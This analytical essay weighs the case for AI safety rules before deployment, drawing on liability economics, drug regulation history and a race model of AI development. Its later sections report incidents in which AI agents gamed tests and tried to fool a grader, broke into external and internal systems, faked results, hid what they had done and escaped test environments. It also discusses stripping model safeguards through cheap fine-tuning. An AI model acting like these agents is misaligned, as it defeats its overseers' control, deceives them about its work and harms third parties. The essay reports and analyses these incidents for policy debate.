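We cannot judge whether an argument's premises are true from the motives of the people who make it. Outsiders can check some premises without trusting a developer, by testing a sepsis tool in other hospitals or counting the apps in a store. They have much less evidence to check a company's claim that one release taught it how to make the next one safe, because the company holds most of the records.

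Commercial interest also affects one of the premises, that someone will correct a harm once use has revealed it. Correction can mean withdrawing a popular feature or postponing a launch, and the company that first learns of the problem usually bears the cost. Concern for its reputation and the threat of lawsuits will sometimes make it act. When they don't, someone else needs the right to see the evidence and the power to order a correction. If a government creates these powers only after the first serious harm, it will not have them in time to respond to that harm.

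## Why set safety rules before deployment?

The case for safety rules before deployment starts with harms that nobody can remedy afterwards. Air Canada could compensate a customer misled by its chatbot, but no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic engineered with an AI model's help. Supporters of early rules disagree about how strict they should be, but most rely on similar premises.

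### Harms to people who did not choose the risk

Some harms are irreversible or too large for anyone to compensate. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, connects this to limited liability, which means shareholders can lose only what they invested. States allow this on the understanding that insurance, bonds and compensation funds will pay the victims if, for instance, a chemical plant explodes. These arrangements assume that money can make up for the harm, which it could not do after a catastrophe that killed millions.

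The victims may also have had no say in taking the risk. Wildavsky's jogger accepts a small risk and gets the benefit, but if criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, its patients may never have used one. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious compared with its competitors.

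Markets protect bystanders less well than they protect customers. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) explains that customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to make it safer even if nobody sues. Pedestrians can't create this incentive because they aren't buying the product.

Lock-in makes mistakes harder to correct, and for AI companies it can begin before a product is on sale. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. A company with such commitments can still withdraw a dangerous model, but it then has to pay for them without the revenue from that model.

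Supporters also point out that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. This is a strong argument for making developers disclose what they know, but a weaker one for letting officials block a release, because the officials would know less than the developers.

Even if all this is true, early rules help only if someone can recognise a dangerous model before its release and do something about it. Otherwise, a compulsory test just delays the harm.

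### Weights that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the model's weights online, and copies spread far beyond the people Meta had approved. Nobody has tied a catastrophe to the leak, and many researchers found the model useful. But if the model had turned out to be dangerous, Meta could not have recalled the copies.

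Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the requests, add a filter or close an account. They can also train it further. Janků cites experiments in which researchers overrode a model's safeguards by training it on a few harmful examples, and says this may cost as little as $200. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with a new filter, which it could not have added to downloaded copies.

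A developer that publishes weights also has to consider what people will be able to do with them later. According to Janků's article for the Centre for Future Generations, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both found that extra tools and supporting software can give a model dangerous abilities that it lacks alone. A model that passed every test at release could therefore become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

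But an irreversible release is not necessarily harmful. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, one more adds little to the danger. Defenders keep their copies too, and Hugging Face relied on an open model when it came under attack. Some dangers also shrink as people prepare for them. For example, a model that finds flaws in old software becomes less useful to criminals once companies fix those flaws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that biological attacks may be much harder to manage, because the attacker has a strong advantage and the worst case is more severe. The argument for checking weights before publication is therefore strongest for a model that would give many people a new ability to cause harm that is hard to defend against.

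A model's weights can be stolen even if the company never publishes them. Rules that apply only at release don't address this, so some supporters want security requirements throughout development. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's essay, would require large developers to protect their weights against both outsiders and their own staff and to test those defences regularly.

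### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when a society can rely on lawsuits and when it needs safety rules. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, an accident then has probability *p(x)*, and the accident would cause harm *h*. If the company always has to pay for the harm, it will try to minimise

x + p(x)h

This is also the total cost to society, so the company chooses the right amount of care without a regulator. It no longer does so if it may escape a lawsuit or cannot pay in full. If *q* is the chance that it has to answer for the harm and *A* is the most it can pay, it will minimise

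x + q · p(x) · (the smaller of h and A)

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a $200 billion disaster. It saves society an average of $200 million a year, so it is worth buying. But a company that can pay only $20 billion in damages saves itself just $20 million a year and will not buy it.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. These considerations lead to different answers for a hiring program that marks down older applicants and for a cyberattack in which criminals use a frontier model to shut down a country's payment system.

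When companies understand a danger better than officials do, they can also choose better precautions, which favours liability. The vendor of the hiring program knows how it works, but a regulator that collects results from many employers may notice the bias first. For the cyberattack, the developer knows the model best, but the government may know more about attackers and weak points in the payment system. Supporters of early rules often cite the developer's superior knowledge, but it weakens their case here unless the rules make the developer share it. Courts have a similar problem, because a judge deciding whether a company was negligent has to know how much care would have been enough.

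**Whether the injurer can pay.** A vendor or large employer can usually compensate rejected applicants, but the losses from a national payments failure could exceed what a developer owns. Anthropic was seeking a valuation near $2 trillion in October 2026, so it could in principle pay for a very large disaster. But investors would probably value it at much less after it caused one.

One reason to set safety rules before deployment is that victims may not sue. Hidden bias in hiring, for example, would often not lead to a lawsuit. Shavell proposes raising the damages for such harms, so that if one victim in 50 sues successfully, the court awards 50 times the loss. That could work against a vendor able to pay, but it would do nothing about a developer that could not pay even the original amount. Victims of the cyberattack would know they had been harmed, but they might never find out which model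 the criminals used, and the developer would blame the criminals.

Regulation costs money whether or not anything goes wrong, whereas lawsuits cost money only after harm. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Thousands of employers use hiring software, so inspecting every use would be expensive. But only a few companies develop frontier models, and testing those models would cost little compared with the damage from a successful attack.

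The case for safety rules is stronger for the cyberattack than for the hiring program, mostly because nobody could pay for the damage and the attack would be hard to trace. A duty to tell applicants about the software and keep records of its results would make lawsuits over the hiring program much more effective. An agency could then bring cases too small for any one applicant to pursue. The EU nevertheless included hiring software among the uses that need safeguards in advance. That decision is easier to justify as protection of a basic right than on Shavell's grounds.

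Governments can combine regulation and liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell found that using both is generally better, because regulators misjudge risk and companies sometimes escape liability. Anthropic's proposed framework would also keep both, since developers that followed its safety rules would get no immunity from lawsuits.

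### What supporters want governments to require

Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers get something wrong. He wants independent experts to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release.

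He used to think it was too early for such rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, for the same reason. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how good AI had become at finding security flaws.

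The framework is less like aviation law than the essay suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless the government had a reason to stop it. The developer would publish its test results at release, and an outside evaluator would regularly review its risk reports. An agency could act if the developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models in use. It could seek fines or a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases restrict models that people were already using.

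The framework also lists ways to limit the agency's power. For instance, the agency might have to ask a court for every remedy, and it could not act on its own opinion of the risk alone. Anthropic offers these as options and says governments could start with a lighter approach.

The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October set a higher bar for suspending a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge for a suspension only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Requiring the risk to be imminent could be a serious obstacle, because a model that can help design a pathogen may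 not pose an imminent risk until someone starts designing one, and by then a suspension might come too late.

Other proposals differ over whether anyone outside the company can stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not stop one. Senate negotiators would give the government that power, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

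A licensing requirement would go further than any of these, because developers would need permission before releasing a model. If the agency was short of staff or couldn't decide, the model would stay off the market, whereas it would go on sale if the agency only had the power to block it. Common Dreams calls for Congress to pass requirements for licensing and financial guarantees before Anthropic sells shares to the public.

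Janků thinks that even rules at release come too late. If a company decides not to release a dangerous model, someone could still steal it, deploy it by accident or copy it without the developer's safety checks. He therefore wants governments to define some systems that nobody may build and to demand evidence of safety before development starts. He also wants countries to cooperate on development to reduce the pressure to compete.

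This proposal is harder to carry out if, as he argues, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. A developer would need to predict those abilities to show that a model was safe before building it. A government could instead ban certain designs, such as systems that pursue long-term plans on their own, or limit computing power. Such a rule would be simple to write but would probably stop some harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

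In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between acting and waiting, but they are less certain about what the rules should contain. They compare waiting to letting pollution happen and cleaning it up afterwards. Parson's history of polluting cars suggests that a late clean-up can work if the damage is reversible, so the comparison is weaker for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to gather evidence throughout a rule's life and to improve both the rule and their own methods of learning.

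Janků, Amodei, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser disagree about how much a government has to know before it sets rules. Janků would forbid some systems before anyone has seen them, Amodei waited for a model that demonstrated the danger, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser would begin with tentative rules and expect to change them. Tentative rules suit mistakes in the law better than mistakes about the technology, because a parliament that repeals a bad rule the next year still cannot recall model weights that the rule failed to keep private.

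### Thalidomide and the missing drugs

People on both sides of this debate cite the history of drug regulation. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations in an estimated 10,000 or more babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence, and the drug never went on sale.

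Kelsey did this under a law that already required proof of safety. Congress passed a stricter one in 1962, after the scandal, but its main new requirement was proof that a drug worked. It also removed the FDA's 180-day deadline and let the agency supervise clinical trials. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, traces the law to Senate hearings on high prices and exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that by the time doctors learned what the company had known about a drug from the start, the company already had new products to replace it.

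Kelsey's success is a less straightforward argument for testing than it looks. According to an article in the magazine *Regulation* (Cato Institute, 2024), the FDA had not rejected thalidomide and might eventually have approved it. Two drug researchers quoted in the article thought that even the 1962 law would not have kept the drug out, given the animal tests of the time. If they were right, the delay protected Americans more than the testing did, because doctors in other countries discovered the harm to early users there while the FDA was still asking questions. Developers often release an AI model in many countries at once, so no later group of users can learn from harm to an earlier one.

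Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured what the 1962 law cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, he assumed that the size of the market determined how many drugs companies wanted to have on sale, and that each year they closed part of the gap:

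new drugs this year = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already available)

Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated *k* at about 0.67, meaning companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, on average 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the law. Patients saved some money on useless drugs but lost far more from the absence of good ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

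The FDA and others replied that researchers were running out of promising discoveries. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly answers this. A worldwide shortage of ideas would have affected both countries, but the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to only about half as many in 1966–71.

His estimate also calls for caution because it depends heavily on a simple model that he fitted to 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery that never came. He also leaves the law's effects on safety to a longer study, and preventing a single disaster on the scale of thalidomide could change the balance. Policymakers gave such research an "exceedingly chilly" reception, according to a Cato Institute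 essay on drug regulation.

The law probably kept some useful drugs from patients, though nobody can be confident how many. But much of the loss Peltzman measured came from making companies prove that a drug worked. Amodei and Anthropic would test models for a few severe dangers and let customers decide whether the models are useful. A law that made developers prove the benefits of every chatbot would resemble the drug law much more closely.

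### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner examined that claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They wrote it for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of cases in which governments mostly ignored evidence of danger for too long. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation.

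They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met this test. About a third involved real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged sensitive forests though some critics had dismissed it. Scientists were still uncertain about another third. In most of the rest, the government had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the action had created a new risk.

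The four genuine cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, extra corn planting against a crop disease that did not return, and the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu. The campaign began after a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey, killing one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but no epidemic occurred, and some people died because of the programme.

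One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was clearer evidence of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and they had some reason to, because in 1957 a flu epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached patients. Still, the adviser's plan would have let them decide later whether to vaccinate, and Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep such choices open.

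Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence does refute many of the critics' stories, but four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because they studied cases that critics had complained about rather than a sample of all precautionary rules. Their definition of a false alarm excludes rules that addressed a real but tiny risk at enormous cost, and it doesn't count uncertain cases as mistakes. It would also miss most of the harm that Peltzman described, since nobody can identify the drugs that companies never developed.

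Two of the four cases are not very relevant to AI either, because the government promoted something instead of restricting it. The limits on food irradiation are the closest parallel. The FDA was slow to allow irradiation, which kills dangerous bacteria in food, and people who fell ill from those bacteria had no reason to blame the agency.

### Officials who know too little

Amodei accepts the objection, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary rules. He says a fixed list of safety requirements is likely to omit some of the biggest risks and direct 95% of the compliance effort to unimportant items. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy.

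He argues that the risks are now clear enough for narrow rules, and that transparency has given lawmakers information they can use. But by his own account, the evidence was strongest for cyberattacks. He wrote in June that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from autonomous AI might come soon after. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month, which added to the evidence about loss of control. For biological weapons, he is still asking for rules before the harm has appeared. That may be right, but it needs a different defence from the one he gives for cybersecurity.

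Kevin Frazier, a technology-law researcher, is less willing to trust legislators. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), a response to an essay by Amodei, he criticises proposals in Utah and Washington to remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI companion. He argues that nobody knows whether the reminders work, and that users might learn to ignore important warnings. He wants laws to fund research into their own effects and to expire unless legislators renew them.

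An expiry date is a sensible way to get rid of a rule that requires a useless reminder. It is riskier for a rule that requires a test meant to prevent rare disasters, because several years without a disaster could mean either that the test works or that there was never any danger. Anthropic suggests that an agency review every year which developers the rules cover. That would at least keep the protection in place while officials correct it.

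Officials do not need to understand a model as well as its developer does if they can appoint evaluators who do and give them full access. Anthropic concedes that there are too few qualified evaluators and that the tests have limits. A government could pay to train more evaluators now, whatever it decides about blocking releases.

### Rules that suit the companies they bind

The economist Marc T. Law describes George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture. Established companies may seek regulation because it protects their profits by keeping out new competitors, partly through compliance costs that small firms struggle to meet.

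Anthropic would exempt smaller companies. Its framework covers only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Frazier reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost, because they may build on a large developer's model and face its restrictions, or expect to cross the threshold if they succeed.

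Incumbents can also capture a law by keeping it weak. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while milder ones that resembled the industry's existing practices became law. That is consistent with capture, but legislators may have preferred rules they knew companies could follow. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. Charlie Bullock, an independent lawyer at LawAI, wrote on X that the bill was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act.

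A more practical worry is that Anthropic's bill would let developers pay their own evaluators. The fee could not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again may still be lenient. Anthropic's framework had suggested better protections, including a common fund to pay evaluators and, in the most serious cases, random assignment of highly rated ones. Congress could adopt these protections without accepting the rest of the company's bill.

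The possibility of regulatory capture is a good reason to look closely at who writes and enforces a rule. It doesn't favour waiting until after deployment to regulate, because companies also lobby against regulation, and some of them benefit from a market with no safety rules.

### Moving to another country

Strict rules might also drive developers abroad. Something similar can happen with drugs, since Peltzman's figures show that the American share of new drugs fell relative to Britain's. But he noted that most of Britain's new drugs came from companies with large sales in the United States. If American approval cost too much, such a company might not develop a drug for either country. When a company sells a product directly, where its customers are can matter more than where its laboratory is. An AI developer that moved to Singapore would still have to obey American law to serve American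 hospitals.

This gives a large market some power over foreign companies, and a small one much less. It also does little about open weights, because a criminal in Ohio can download a model that a Chinese company has published, whatever Congress requires of Anthropic. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though this doesn't make the plan wrong.

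Rules in one country can delay the spread of a dangerous ability more reliably than they can prevent it. A delay of a few months may give banks enough time to repair their software, but it is unlikely to be enough to prepare a health system for a new pathogen.

### What the precautionary principle leaves out

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle ignores the risks of precaution. If possible serious harm is enough to justify a restriction, and the restriction could also cause serious harm, the principle forbids both imposing the restriction and not imposing it. He thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers much more easily than others. For example, an injury caused by a new drug is more likely to make the news than a death that an unapproved drug would have prevented.

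Regulators can avoid the contradiction by comparing both sets of risks. Hansen and Tickner describe how American officials did this in the 1970s with nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the officials lowered the permitted amount in bacon instead of banning nitrites, and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, those chemicals were undetectable in nearly all bacon.

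Amodei makes a similar comparison and reaches opposite conclusions for two industries. He wants stricter checks on frontier models but faster approval of the medicines that AI may help discover, which now take seven or eight years to get through regulation. These positions are consistent if a bad model could do far more damage than a bad drug, and if a few months of testing would do much less harm than years of delay. Sunstein also accepts extra precaution against catastrophes, provided that governments count its costs.

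Withholding a model can also create safety risks. A model good enough to attack a payment system could also find the flaws that its defenders need to fix, so an agency that withholds it from everyone may leave the system exposed for longer. Giving selected defenders early access would reduce that risk, but someone would have to decide which banks, hospitals and countries get it.

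## Are AI companies building systems faster than they can control them?

Most arguments for early rules assume that companies will take too little care without them. According to Shavell, one reason is that a company never pays for most of the damage in a very large disaster. Another reason is competition, because a developer that stops to test a model loses time to its rivals, even if all of them would rather stop and test.

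### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how such a race affects safety. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

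Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by 1/*µ* times that amount, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

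s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such rivals, the chance is 80%. A larger *µ* makes the race safer because differences in capability then decide who wins, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

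Because all the teams cut safety by the same amount, the most capable one still wins, as it would have if they had all been completely safe. Yet each team has a reason to cut safety, since it would fall behind if it were the only one that didn't.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. A close race is therefore the most dangerous kind. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

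| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and mergers. Teams that trust each other could also agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would.

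### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include a government, as a commenter noted in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, but a simple one is easy to add. If a regulator made every team meet the same minimum level of safety, and none went beyond it, the most capable team would still win and the chance of disaster would fall. This is a good argument for shared rules, provided the regulator can measure safety and regulate every team.

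Another comment in the discussion was that a team may need to make its AI somewhat safe to succeed at all. A hospital won't keep paying for a model that invents test results. But customers mostly reward a company for protecting them and have less reason to pay for protecting bystanders.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in hostility between teams, uncertain information, and how a real race develops over time. The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Real companies release one system after another, and even an unfinished system can do harm.

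Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the AI industry, so the percentages are illustrations. In the model, companies that all dread a disaster could still make one likely, so a chief executive's sincere worry is little reassurance. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

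### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, some of which were impossible to pass. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat. OpenAI first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A later inquiry found that the attack was part of an effort to learn how to fool the tests' automated grader.

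The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into several systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. They also got into computers inside OpenAI and exposed some of its internal data on the public internet. The damage was small and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's failure to notice is more worrying, because it means that for two months the company was not in control of systems it was running itself.

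METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote it at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, the only place they could read the agents' records, and were allowed to examine only the week of the attack. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the break-in at OpenAI itself was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's report covers the whole two months, but in less depth.

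The researchers received more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, too many to read in the time they had. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' reasoning. The researchers didn't catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. When a company needs AI to supervise AI, reviewing a large number of transcripts is a weaker check than it appears.

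Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an expert's impression, since nobody can measure that distance, but few people outside OpenAI have seen as much of the evidence.

Other AI companies had problems like OpenAI's. In May 2026, METR published a review of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or trying to hide what they had done. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from all four companies also escaped test environments that summer and in some cases broke into real systems. These reports don't give the number of tasks on which agents behaved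 well, so we can't calculate how often such incidents happen.

These harms occurred during testing and internal work, before any customer was involved. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered them. Even a rule about internal deployment might not cover some of them, because an agent being tested is not yet doing real work for the company.

Liability law doesn't have this gap, because a company can sue if an agent breaks into its computers, whether or not the developer has released the model. But somebody has to trace the attack first. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told the reporters that he couldn't be sure the OpenAI incident was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. He was presumably talking about federal law, since California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

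Altman made a similar point about companies' own rules in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said the industry's older safety policies had focused on deploying finished models and paid less attention to their development. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before major runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results). This rightly adds a check during development, but OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it.

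### When each model helps build the next

An unreleased model can also affect the world by helping to build its successor. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would build its successors with no human involvement. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far the company had got towards this, and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

METR's researchers plotted the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models by date, including three that the company had not released. Since October 2025, the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it called this figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's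 models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

Outsiders can't fully check the 80% estimate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable worry in a race, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

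Benchmarks also measure well-specified tasks, on which AI may improve faster than on ordinary work. The Tech Trenches blogger, who uses Anthropic's coding tools every day, writes that he avoided the newest model for much of the same year. One customer's experience can't refute METR's measurements, but it is a reason not to read them as a doubling in usefulness.

Rodriguez points out that faster development leaves less time to verify that each model is safe before it helps develop the next. Faster development also makes a company's released products a poorer guide to the models it has internally. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, and a regulator would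 normally see those last.

Anthropic planned to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its internal AI work by the time its AI sped up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks it now has. An estimate of 1.9 can't settle the question, because it has a wide margin of error and AI accounts for only part of it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides whether it has crossed it.

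### What the companies held back

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, *Semafor* reported, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that, when every team knows where the others stand, a company with a smaller lead will think it has to give up more safety to stay ahead.

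Later in the year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down, to their own disadvantage. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so that it could work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The Associated Press reported that this pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

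OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, describes this as a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. The decision did not slow the series for long. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, equalled Anthropic's latest model on one capability index.

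Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had triggered the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and had temporarily limited its employees' use of one model.

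Besides delaying the release, Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Taking researchers away from making models more capable is a real sacrifice, and it is harder to reverse than a delay.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", which is fair if rivals are only a few months behind. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November and began selling shares to the public ten days later. Google didn't wait, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

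Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that day, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed caution. Still, there was no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

Amodei argues that competition can also reward safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Other companies then take more interest in those practices. But he admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying there accelerates the whole field.

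Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Zvi Mowshowitz finds that neither company has yet provided the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

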